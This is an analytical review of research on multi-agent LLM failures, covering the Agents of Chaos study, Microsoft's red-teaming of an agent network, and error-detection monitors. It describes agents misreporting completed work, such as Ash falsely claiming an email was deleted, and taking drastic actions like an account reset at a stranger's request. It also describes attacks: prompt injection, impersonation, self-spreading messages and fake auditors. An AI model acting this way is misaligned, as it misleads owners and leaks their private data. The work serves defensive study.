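Decentralised teams have a higher amplification figure than centralised ones but succeed slightly more often, so amplification does not predict success rate. Amplification also had no significant effect of its own in the statistical model that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to all 260 combinations. Their data do support the weaker claim that teams without any checking do worse.

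In teams whose members reviewed one another's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. The simple model assumed that the checker caught 90% of errors. If a real checker removed 22.7% of the errors at each step, a task of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, would succeed about 46% of the time, up from 37% without checking. This estimate is rough because the study counted errors in results, not in individual steps, but it shows how much the benefit of checking depends on the assumed 90%. Checking also introduced new errors: in hybrid teams, 12.4% of the errors were misunderstandings between agents or conflicts over who was doing what, which a single agent cannot make.

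Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams rarely helped where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since surpassed. If the threshold is real, single agents using better models should now exceed it on many more tasks, where teams would rarely help. The exact threshold is less certain, because two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, leaving each score on those benchmarks uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

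Studies also disagree about the best team size. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little room to reason. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that about eight agents is the most efficient size for building web applications. But it let total consumption grow with the team and defined the most efficient size as the one at which each agent used the least text, so this estimate does not reflect how many errors the agents made.

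### Catching the decisive error during a run

Most of this research examines runs after they have ended, which is too late if an agent has already made a payment. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to follow a team's transcript as it grows and, after every step, either let the run continue or raise an alarm. The model is meant to catch the decisive error, which they define as the earliest step whose correction could still have turned the failed run into a success. In one example, a search agent returned the town of Horwich instead of the correct answer, Bolton, and the managing agent kept the wrong town until the end of the run.

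Training such a monitor requires transcripts with the decisive error marked. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues produced some by taking successful runs, inserting a mistake at a chosen step in each and letting the agents continue from there. They discarded the runs in which the agents recovered. For runs that had failed without an inserted mistake, language models proposed the decisive step and other language models voted on the proposals. The two methods produced about 2,300 labelled runs in mathematics, programming and open-ended tasks such as web research.

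On runs held back from training, the trained monitor scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missed errors and wrongly placed alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, scored 46.6. The trained monitor also raised far fewer false alarms, interrupting 2.4% of successful runs compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At these rates, if a company had 1,000 runs and 50 failed, the trained monitor would identify the right step in about 30 of the failures and interrupt about 23 good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would identify the right step in about 27 and interrupt about 410 good runs, enough false alarms that staff would soon stop reading them.

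The monitor scored lower, at 48.7, on open-ended tasks, which most resemble the work that companies give to agents. There is also reason to expect more false alarms in practice, because a strict filter had removed any successful runs with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its stated aim. Nearly all of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined contained some error. Where language models voted on the location of an error, they may have made the same mistake as one another, as Kohli's judges did.

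The idea of a decisive error is also limited because it depends on testing whether a correction would have saved the run. That test requires being able to continue the run from the corrected point, which is possible in a sandbox, and to tell clearly whether the run succeeded.

### Why the results may not carry over to live networks

All of these benchmarks provide either a known answer or a test that the finished work must pass. On a live network, there is often nothing to check the result against until a customer complains. For example, an agent deciding whether a supplier is reliable can be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

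The teams in most of these experiments also worked for a single principal and shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different principals and keep their own private information, and compares their failures with the catalogue of Cemri and colleagues. Some of these failures are not in the catalogue, and others change their meaning. For example, an agent should tell colleagues on its own company's team the highest price the company will pay, but should withhold that price from a seller's agent. Some failures in the catalogue disappear, including the repetition of completed steps, the most common type in Cemri and colleagues' transcripts. A company that relies on a ranking of failures from laboratory teams could therefore focus on the wrong ones.

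The experiments also took place in calmer conditions than live networks. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents and note that current benchmarks leave out real-world feedback loops. Nobody in these studies was trying to spread a message from agent to agent, and the benchmarks were not built to show how agents handle requests that time out. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, 2026) point out that deployed agents must also cope with inconsistent data. For example, an agent that reasons correctly can still act on a record that another system has not yet updated.

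The finding that teams correct their own errors may be the one that applies least to live networks. A benchmark scores only the final answer, so an error that the team corrects along the way only adds time. If the errors in Pitre and colleagues' successful debates had been emails or bank transfers, some would have gone to the wrong people before the teams reached the right conclusion.

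## Agents with real tools in a live laboratory: the Agents of Chaos study

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six agents, and often trying to break them. The agents could email real people, run commands on their own machines and keep notes between conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five in which the agents did not do what the researchers were trying to provoke. Some of the agents' mistakes had effects that someone had to repair.

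### The agents and the people who used them

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and memory. According to *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw had gone viral in late January and attracted millions of users within weeks. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

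Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agent could run any command on this machine, install software and edit its own instructions. Its memory was stored in text files, and OpenClaw added the most important ones to the model's input at every turn. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a group chat service, and had Proton email accounts. Ash also posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The virtual machines kept the agents from reaching the researchers' personal files, but the agents could still reach the outside world through email and the web.

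The researchers were members of a university laboratory and interested collaborators. The study began with a harmless task. The agents received the names of people in the lab and had to find their addresses and send them a greeting. After that, any participant could make ordinary requests, impersonate an owner, apply pressure or plant instructions where an agent would read them.

The agents had full autonomy, but people started most of what they did. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and can also run scheduled jobs. These jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, and even afterwards the agents rarely scheduled work unless their owners told them to. Getting an agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because at first it kept answering the same messages. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), which counts 707 edits to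 text files by three of the agents over 22 days, describes some of their long essays as unprompted. Overall, the cases provide much more evidence about how agents react to people and to each other than about what they do when left alone.

The main weakness, prompt injection, was already well known. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in an email can function as an instruction. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes a single trusted operator and warns that the software does not protect hostile users of a shared agent from one another. Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave such users access because agents open to the public will encounter them.

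### An email that Ash could not delete

Natalie Shapira, who did not own any of the agents, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was. She asked it to delete the email, but nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting emails. It suggested partial solutions, and she kept pressing until it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash wiped its email set-up and could no longer use its mail.

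Ash's owner saw the secret email still in the mailbox on Proton's website, although Ash had claimed that the secret was gone. Ash had deleted only the mail software on its own machine, and Proton stores messages on its servers. The owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

Ash could have asked Shapira to change the password. It did stop to ask for confirmation, as many designers would want before a drastic step, but it asked the person who had made the request rather than the owner, whose email was at stake. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy levels from 0 to 5. An agent at level 3 notices when a task is beyond it and hands the task over to a person. They judge that their agents had a level 2 understanding of their situation but powers suited to level 4.

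A test could easily have missed this. If a developer had given Ash a working delete function and asked it to delete an email, Ash would probably have done so. The reset happened because Ash lacked a tool and the user persisted, and there are far too many such combinations to test them all.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

The agents did most of what strangers asked, including listing and moving files and running commands, as long as the request did not look harmful. After an email to Ash went astray, one researcher said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine.

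Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted personal data about a fictional owner. It refused a direct request for the owner's Social Security number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details. The refusal depended on how the request was worded, although both requests would have disclosed the number.

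Whether Ash obeyed also depended on where the conversation took place. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the same false name. It then followed orders to delete its memory and instruction files and to reassign control over itself. Testing only the first channel would have suggested that Ash could recognise impostors.

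In the last copy of Ash's memory file from the attack, the agent is called Amber, the name the attacker gave it. According to the Agents of Chaos dashboard, Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but that session left no new complete copy of the file. Someone who had only the saved copies could think the attacker was still in control.

### Two agents that kept replying

At one point, Ash and Flux seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their alarmed owner shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

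Their first attempt failed. Ash watched its files for about three minutes, found that they were stable and stopped. In the second, Ash was asked to monitor a file that the monitoring itself would change. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code to compare itself with the other. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

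Finally, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. In the first version of the study, Shapira and colleagues report that the agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the online edition, which links the cases to the raw logs, they report instead that the exchange lasted about an hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The one-hour figure is more credible because readers can check it against the logs. Flux had also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely, which may have made the conversation seem to be still running.

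People with full access to both agents first overestimated the length of the exchange by a factor of about 200. Even the original figure of 60,000 tokens was small, roughly the length of a short novel. The background programs are more worrying, because a brief request left them running on the owner's machine with no end date.

Each message in an exchange like this triggers one reply, so the multiplier, as defined for the booksellers' programs, is 1, and the traffic neither grows nor dies out. If three agents each answered every message from the other two, each message would trigger two replies, and a single opening message would lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages in the tenth round. The study did not test this, but adding a third agent to the same chat would create the conditions for it.

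### A rule book that one agent passed to another

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent Flux manipulative emails. Ash later removed people from the server, including Shapira, because of a list of supposedly banned members.

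The two versions of the study differ here too. In the first, Ash readily complied with the holidays. In the online edition, it refused about half the time, and the researcher then reworded the rules, sometimes using what Ash had written in its refusal, until it complied. The refusals make the agent look better but don't help its owner much, because if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

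Ash also sent the link to Jarvis and explained the rules, although neither the researcher nor the document had told Ash to. The researcher could still edit the document, so every agent that opened the link would have seen any later change. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis acted on the document, so the case shows that an unsafe practice can reach a second agent, but not that the second agent will adopt it. A case with two agents also can't show how far such a practice would spread in a larger population, which Microsoft later tested with more than a hundred agents.

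People can also be recipients. After the two-week period, Shapira posed as Ash's owner and told it to spread a fabricated warning about a dangerous man. Ash emailed it to its whole contact list, and within minutes participants were asking her about the message.

Blocking advice between agents would also block useful help. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's requests to move files looked like an attempt to probe their systems.

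### When an agent's report and the system disagree

Several agents made statements about themselves or their work that the researchers could compare with other evidence.

| What the agent reported or promised | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Ash had deleted the secret email | The email was still in the mailbox on Proton's website |
| Ash had deleted a researcher's details from its memory | The names were gone from its files, but the current conversation still contained them |
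| Ash was "done responding" | It went on answering whenever someone new wrote to it |
| Mira would refuse one researcher's file requests in future | Mira's memory files contained no lasting record of the new policy |

Such statements can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, because people and other agents may act on them. An owner who believes an email is gone has no reason to look for it or to change the password.

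There are three possible explanations for Ash's report about the email. Ash may have mistaken the software on its machine for the mailbox. It may have failed to check the result. Or it may have reported a deletion even though it had registered that the email still existed.

More than one of these can be true, and misunderstanding the system can make an agent's check useless. If Ash had looked for the email on its own machine after the reset, it would have found nothing, which would have seemed to confirm the deletion. A useful check needs a postcondition, a directly checkable statement about the system that must be true if the action succeeded. Here, the postcondition would be that the message no longer appears in the Proton mailbox, where the owner looked.

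The study's evidence is not enough to tell the explanations apart with confidence. The logs can show whether Ash ran a check, because a check is an action. It is harder to tell whether Ash misunderstood the situation or made a misleading statement about it. If Ash wrote before the report that Proton keeps its own copy, that would count against the first explanation, but the absence of such a note would settle little, since written reasoning can be incomplete. Shapira and colleagues do not try to decide between the explanations. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only its observable behaviour and what it reported about itself.

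The case of the researcher's details shows how hard this is even with more evidence. When another researcher pointed out that Ash still knew the name, Ash correctly explained the difference between its files and the current conversation. It could evidently draw that distinction, but the distinction may have played no part when it wrote earlier that the record was gone.

An experiment can separate the explanations by controlling what the agent has been told. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses 100 simulated tasks in which a tool explicitly reports a failure, such as a missing attachment or a refused permission. If the agent still reports success, a hidden failure can't be the reason. In some tasks, the user also pressures the agent, including by asking it to conceal the failure. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that honesty, meaning whether a model states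 what it believes, can also be measured separately from accuracy.

Later studies suggest that the gap is common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. A mistaken view of a remote system is unlikely to explain the false claims, because the agent's own input showed which files it had opened. Failing to mention an incomplete review is weaker evidence, since the agent may have lost track of what it had read.

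*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 runs on research tasks. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to the model Doug and Mira ran on, so newer models have not removed the problem. Neither figure applies directly to deleting an email, which is a much shorter task.

### What the agents refused to do

The agents also withstood many attacks. One of them refused to spread a disguised message that told other agents to send out their identifiers and post false news. It decoded the hidden text and recognised the same instructions in an image. It also dismissed fake system commands in more than 14 variations. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email even after Shapira presented the request as a harmless exercise. Jarvis had disclosed the planted bank details but refused to alter them in the stored mail, although it had the access to do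 so.

These refusals are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Even if the attempts were independent, fourteen refusals in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attack that works up to 19% of the time. Several researchers also failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them found a way that worked.

Agents can also refuse correctly for poor reasons. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, and wrote that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the story. To confirm their judgement, they relied on a reply from the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. Each then took the other's agreement as further support. They were right, and a test that scored only the outcome would have counted this as a success, but they would probably have reached the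 same conclusion if the accounts really had been stolen.

### From single cases to rates

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, as in the security tests that companies commission of their own systems. This is sound for their purpose, but they did not set out to estimate how often agents fail, and their cases provide no rates. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt to expose a vulnerability, so a success might have been one of five attempts or one of five hundred.

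A single run can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) generally repeated each condition 15 times because an agent behaved very differently under identical conditions. In some runs but not others, it put up to fifty clients' addresses where every recipient could see them.

The cases do not show which model is safer either. Most of the serious failures involved agents using Kimi K2.5, but those agents were on a different server from Doug and Mira, and different people attacked them in different ways. The participants were AI researchers who knew where such systems tend to break, so ordinary users would probably cause these failures less often, though determined criminals would have more than two weeks to try. Newer models have replaced both models tested, which limits what the cases can show about current agents.

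Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, used his talk *State of the Claw* to dispute demonstrations that ignore the recommended settings or deliberately expand an agent's powers. A summary of the talk, *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, lists *Agents of Chaos* among them. According to OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, the project's maintainers also said that the study did not compare OpenClaw with any similar product and that it created some of the weaknesses itself by connecting the agents to Moltbook.

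The objection about settings is fair for the cases that depended on strangers in a shared chat. The online edition describes the set-up as "homebrewed" and acknowledges that it did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. Another version of OpenClaw's guidance does support group chats, but only among people who trust each other. The objection is weaker for the false report about the email, because an owner alone with the agent could have asked for the same deletion and received the same false answer. Moltbook played no part in that deletion or in the disclosure of the 124 emails. The lack of a comparison mainly weakens claims that OpenClaw in particular is to blame.

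Wei and colleagues came closest to testing whether the recommended use would have been safe. They gave an agent a single user and hid hostile instructions in the files, emails or web pages it read during normal work. The test used 120 cases, five models and three trials of each case. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 40.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1. The rate for Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, was 60.8%, with a range of about 52% to 70% from sampling error alone. Keeping strangers out of the chat therefore does not solve the problem if their text can still reach the agent.

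Wei and colleagues refined these attacks over many rounds, so the success rates are higher than they would be in everyday use. Success also depended heavily on the type of harm. No attack got Sonnet 4.6 to carry out a destructive action or forward login details, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. On two other frameworks, the success rates against Sonnet 4.6 were 45.8% and 48.6%. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework, but with 120 cases per framework, differences of this size could be due to chance. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which covers six related products with 205 test cases, likewise argues for testing models and frameworks together.

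None of this measures how often an agent would repeat Ash's mistake. *Memphis* (2026) shows how researchers could measure it. It takes failures that one agent made in a real job, recreates the job in a simulator, and counts how many of 15 runs with each of two models show the same failures. Two AI raters that could not see the run names agreed on 107 of 120 labels, but both found more failures than the researchers had. A similar test for Ash's mistake would use a simulated mailbox with no delete function and a user who keeps asking the agent to delete an email.

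## Over a hundred agents on one platform: Microsoft's tests

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* were too few to show how far a message can travel. Microsoft's researchers attacked a larger network of more than a hundred agents, which had already been conversing for weeks on an internal platform. *Red-teaming a network of agents*, which Microsoft Research published on 30 April 2026, describes four kinds of attack that worked and a defence that nobody had planned.

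### The platform

Each agent acted for a person, and some people had more than one agent. The agents ran on several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5) and had persistent memory. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so they kept posting and messaging even when no person was involved. They had a public forum, private messages, a meeting scheduler, a wallet and a marketplace.

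The platform had three basic safeguards. Agents voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. Every agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could take only a limited number of actions.

Microsoft ran the platform and could read its logs, so the tests were an example of what Reid and colleagues call singular governance. But the agents worked for different people and held different private data. The researchers were also trying to do damage, whereas in the experiments on teams, errors grew even though everyone involved wanted the right answer.

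### What the marketplace had shown

Several of the same researchers had tested agents as buyers and sellers six months earlier. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, which stood for restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask businesses for details, choose an offer and pay. Each purchase earned the customer

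*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid, *F* is 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it missed any, and *V* is twice the average price of the items requested. If the flautas cost $11 on average, an agent that paid $11 gained $11 for its customer at the right restaurant and lost $11 at one without live music.

When given the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made the choices worse still. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

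The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won 60–100% of the time and third offers rarely won, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% when hiring contractors, a ratio of 4.5, which is below that range. Even at that ratio, a restaurant would probably gain more from answering faster than from improving its food. The simulation could not show whether restaurants would act on this, because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier rounds.

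Some businesses in the simulation claimed false awards, spread scare stories about competitors or planted instructions for the customers' agents. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but planted instructions often diverted every payment when the agents ran on GPT-4o. These results alone made it reasonable to hope that better models would solve the problem.

### One message and six agents

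In the first network test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent. All six agents in the test group followed its instructions, each disclosing private data from its principal's wallet and forwarding the request to another agent it picked from the directory. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The message used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the people whose agents had complied. The calls also used up capacity that the agents might have needed for their ordinary work.

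In a later post, Microsoft wrote that such messages had passed through more than 100 agents. The original, more detailed account puts the number at six. The later figure is probably a mix-up, since the platform had over 100 agents and the test involved over 100 model calls. In the same post, Microsoft contrasts Sonnet 4.5's near immunity in the marketplace with GPT-5's difficulties on the network. This comparison can't show that the network made the difference, because the models and attacks also differed and the original account doesn't break down its results by model.

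### How far a message spreads

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number *R*, the average number of further people that each infected person infects. For messages, *R* is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses the simplest version,

*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader both follows it and passes it on.

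Suppose each agent sends the message to one other, which complies with probability 0.9. Then *R* is 0.9, and the expected number of agents reached, including the first, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Now suppose each agent contacts three others, and each of those complies with probability 0.5. The message is less persuasive, but *R* is 1.5, and after ten rounds it reaches about 58 new agents per round (1.5¹⁰) if the population is large enough. If a fraction *r* of all agents always refuse, *R* falls to 1.5 × (1 − *r*). The message keeps spreading unless more than a third of the agents refuse it, which brings *R* below 1.

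The second message can die out early by chance. The probability *q* of this satisfies *q* = (0.5 + 0.5*q*)³, which gives about 0.24. A tester who tried it once might see it die out and wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

The message in Microsoft's test went to one agent at a time and every agent complied, so *R* was 1, the highest value possible for such a chain. The message could keep circulating, but the number of copies could not increase. One run with six agents is a weak measurement of *p*. If the true value were 0.9, the message would get through all five handovers 59% of the time. The later circuits add little evidence, since an agent that has complied once will probably do so again.

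On a forum where every agent reads every post, *k* is the number of agents minus one. With 100 agents, *R* exceeds 1 when just over 1% of readers pass a post on. If agents refused 95% of the time, *R* would still be about 5. Real readers miss most posts, so the effective *k* is smaller. Even so, a level of caution that stops a private message from spreading may be far too low to stop a public post.

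Measured values of *R* are rare. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports some from simulations with 30 agents, in which agents affected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. Later, *R* fell below 1 because few unaffected agents remained. Overall, 53% of affected agents did not pass the attack on, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the spread. Protecting a few widely read agents might therefore limit the spread more than protecting many at random. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, so ordinary mistakes would probably spread less easily.

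*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, 21 to 32. This projection assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that operators clean up 5% of affected agents per cycle. If they cleaned up half instead, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4. Most of the difference from the simulations could therefore come from one guess about how quickly operators respond.

The threshold at *R* = 1 also rests on assumptions, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the main ones: affected agents act independently, conditions stay roughly constant and unaffected agents do not run out. Real groups of agents share models and login details, and defenders adapt. Agents that all run on one model may nearly all comply or nearly all refuse, much as they tend to make the same errors in a vote.

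Both factors are also hard to know in advance. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks they took over after another model had started on a harmful plan. The researchers gave the agents these unfinished tasks directly and did not observe a chain from agent to agent. Still, the result suggests that *p* can be high even for agents that almost never misbehave alone. *k* can also be higher than the designer intended, as when isolated test agents at OpenAI communicated through unauthorised channels.

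### A false accusation and three false auditors

In the second test, Microsoft's researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more agents to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

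Votes and comments made the post more visible, which attracted more agents, and the claims they invented then looked like evidence to the next readers. The safeguards did not stop this feedback loop. If the 30-minute delay had covered comments as well as posts, the accuser would have needed more than two days to write its 108 comments. The voting system could have made the damage worse, because an agent with a low score loses some of its tools, whether it is an attacker, a victim or the one agent that objects. Microsoft Research does not report that any agent lost tools this way.

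In the third test, three accounts under the researchers' control posed as independent auditors. All three messaged each target agent about a fictitious audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many of the agents complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attackers to its own standing instructions, where the text could influence everything the agent did later. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of it.

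The formula for independent votes counts three judges whose errors have a correlation of 1 as 3 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 1 judge, but the agents counted them as three. The agents asked for a second opinion as a careful person might, just as Doug and Mira had when they checked an impostor's story with the account he claimed to have lost. Some agents refused anyway, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". An agent cannot tell from the messages alone whether the senders are independent, so it needs other information, such as who registered the accounts.

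### Losing track of the source

The fourth test concerned attribution. The researchers asked one agent to befriend a second and find out about its set-up. The first agent wrote its own, friendlier message instead of forwarding theirs, and expanded the request into a questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, all of which went back to the researchers. Nothing the second agent saw in the conversation indicated that the researchers were involved.

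The person the first agent worked for did not know about any of this either. In other cases, agents sent fake security alerts to the people they worked for, so false information also reached people the attacker had never contacted.

An operator with all the logs could trace the request better than either agent, because it could see that the first agent received a request shortly before it began asking questions. But the agent had rewritten the request, so a search for copied text would find nothing, and the operator would have to judge from timing and content whether one message caused the other. Microsoft's researchers did not face this problem because they had sent the original request themselves. If the two agents belonged to different companies, neither company would have logs of the whole chain.

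### Moltbook and the question of who was posting

On an open platform, it can be unclear whether an agent wrote a message. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents on which Ash posted, opened in late January 2026. By 2 February it was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). By then, security researchers had found its database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of around 88 each, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Anyone with an agent's access key could also post under its name.

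Most of the activity was shallow. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 60% of the posts received no comments. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 97.3% of comments got no upvotes. A false accusation here would usually have drawn little attention, but not always, since one post attracted more than 25,000 comments.

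News coverage had focused on agents that seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion or declare hostility to humans. Li used the timing of posts to investigate whether people were behind this behavior. The OpenClaw software activates an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six viral themes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts, which often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, wrote 32% of the comments in the main sample.

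The finding about the four accounts is solid, but the timing test is unreliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, although they were plainly automated. The busiest agent had a median interval of 0.012 seconds between actions. A change of schedule could also mislead the test. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for one week and exactly every half hour for the next would score about 1.24 and count as human-influenced. Such a change may have happened. Li gives the minimum interval between an agent's visits as four hours, Zerhoudi and colleagues give it as 30 minutes, and Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times during those 40 days.

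Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to renew their agents' access by hand. But Li writes in one place that the irregular accounts returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did. Li did not know any account's status for certain, and 82% of authors had posted too rarely to classify. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) also used other signs, such as whether an account went quiet overnight, and concluded that posting was mostly automated.

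Both conclusions could be true, because a program can automatically post what a person has told it to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) adds that any post an agent might write by itself could also have come from its owner's private instructions. A single post therefore cannot show whether an agent acted on its own, although timing and other patterns can still provide evidence about large groups. To know whether an agent came up with a religion, an investigator would need to see its private instructions.

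### Would the agents' own defence last?

Microsoft's researchers did have those instructions, which makes their report of a spontaneous defence more credible. A few agents began warning others about suspicious messages. One did so often, although it had been told only in general terms to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers picked up the same norms before anyone attacked them.

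A similar case on Moltbook is much harder to interpret. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, mostly about how agents can trust one another. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that the agent's regular job was to build a security tool for its owner, which could easily explain its interest in trust.

Microsoft Research doesn't report success rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of the effect is unknown. A few cautious agents would not be enough in any case, since more than a third of the population has to refuse in the example with an *R* of 1.5.

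Some evidence suggests that warnings work. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that ideas spread between agents through open persuasion failed to spread to agents with an explicit warning about such ideas. But a warning posted on a forum protects an agent only while it remains in the agent's input or memory, and newer posts will eventually displace it. The population may also change quickly. On Moltbook, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had gone silent by the end of the 40 days, so a norm there would need constant relearning. Attackers can also reword their requests, as one researcher did whenever Ash refused a new rule.

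A more basic problem is that agents adopt what they read from other agents. This is why both the manifesto and the false accusation spread, and both looked like security warnings. Agents that learn to take their peers' warnings seriously may be more likely to join in the next false accusation.

Even agents that recognise a problem may be unable to stop it. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems, and some learned to cheat. According to Import AI (2026), the cheating suddenly spread, and other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools.

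Limits built into the platform are probably more durable than norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that rate limits and content filters changed behaviour on Moltbook immediately, while agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in their checklist. Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many times a message can pass from agent to agent, quarantining suspected outbreaks, and recording where information came from. With a limit of three handovers, the message with an *R* of 1.5 would reach about eight agents on average and then stop. But this only works if the platform recognises the message each time it is passed on. In the fourth test, an agent turned a short request into its own questionnaire, which a simple counter would have treated as a new message.

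## Agents that change production systems

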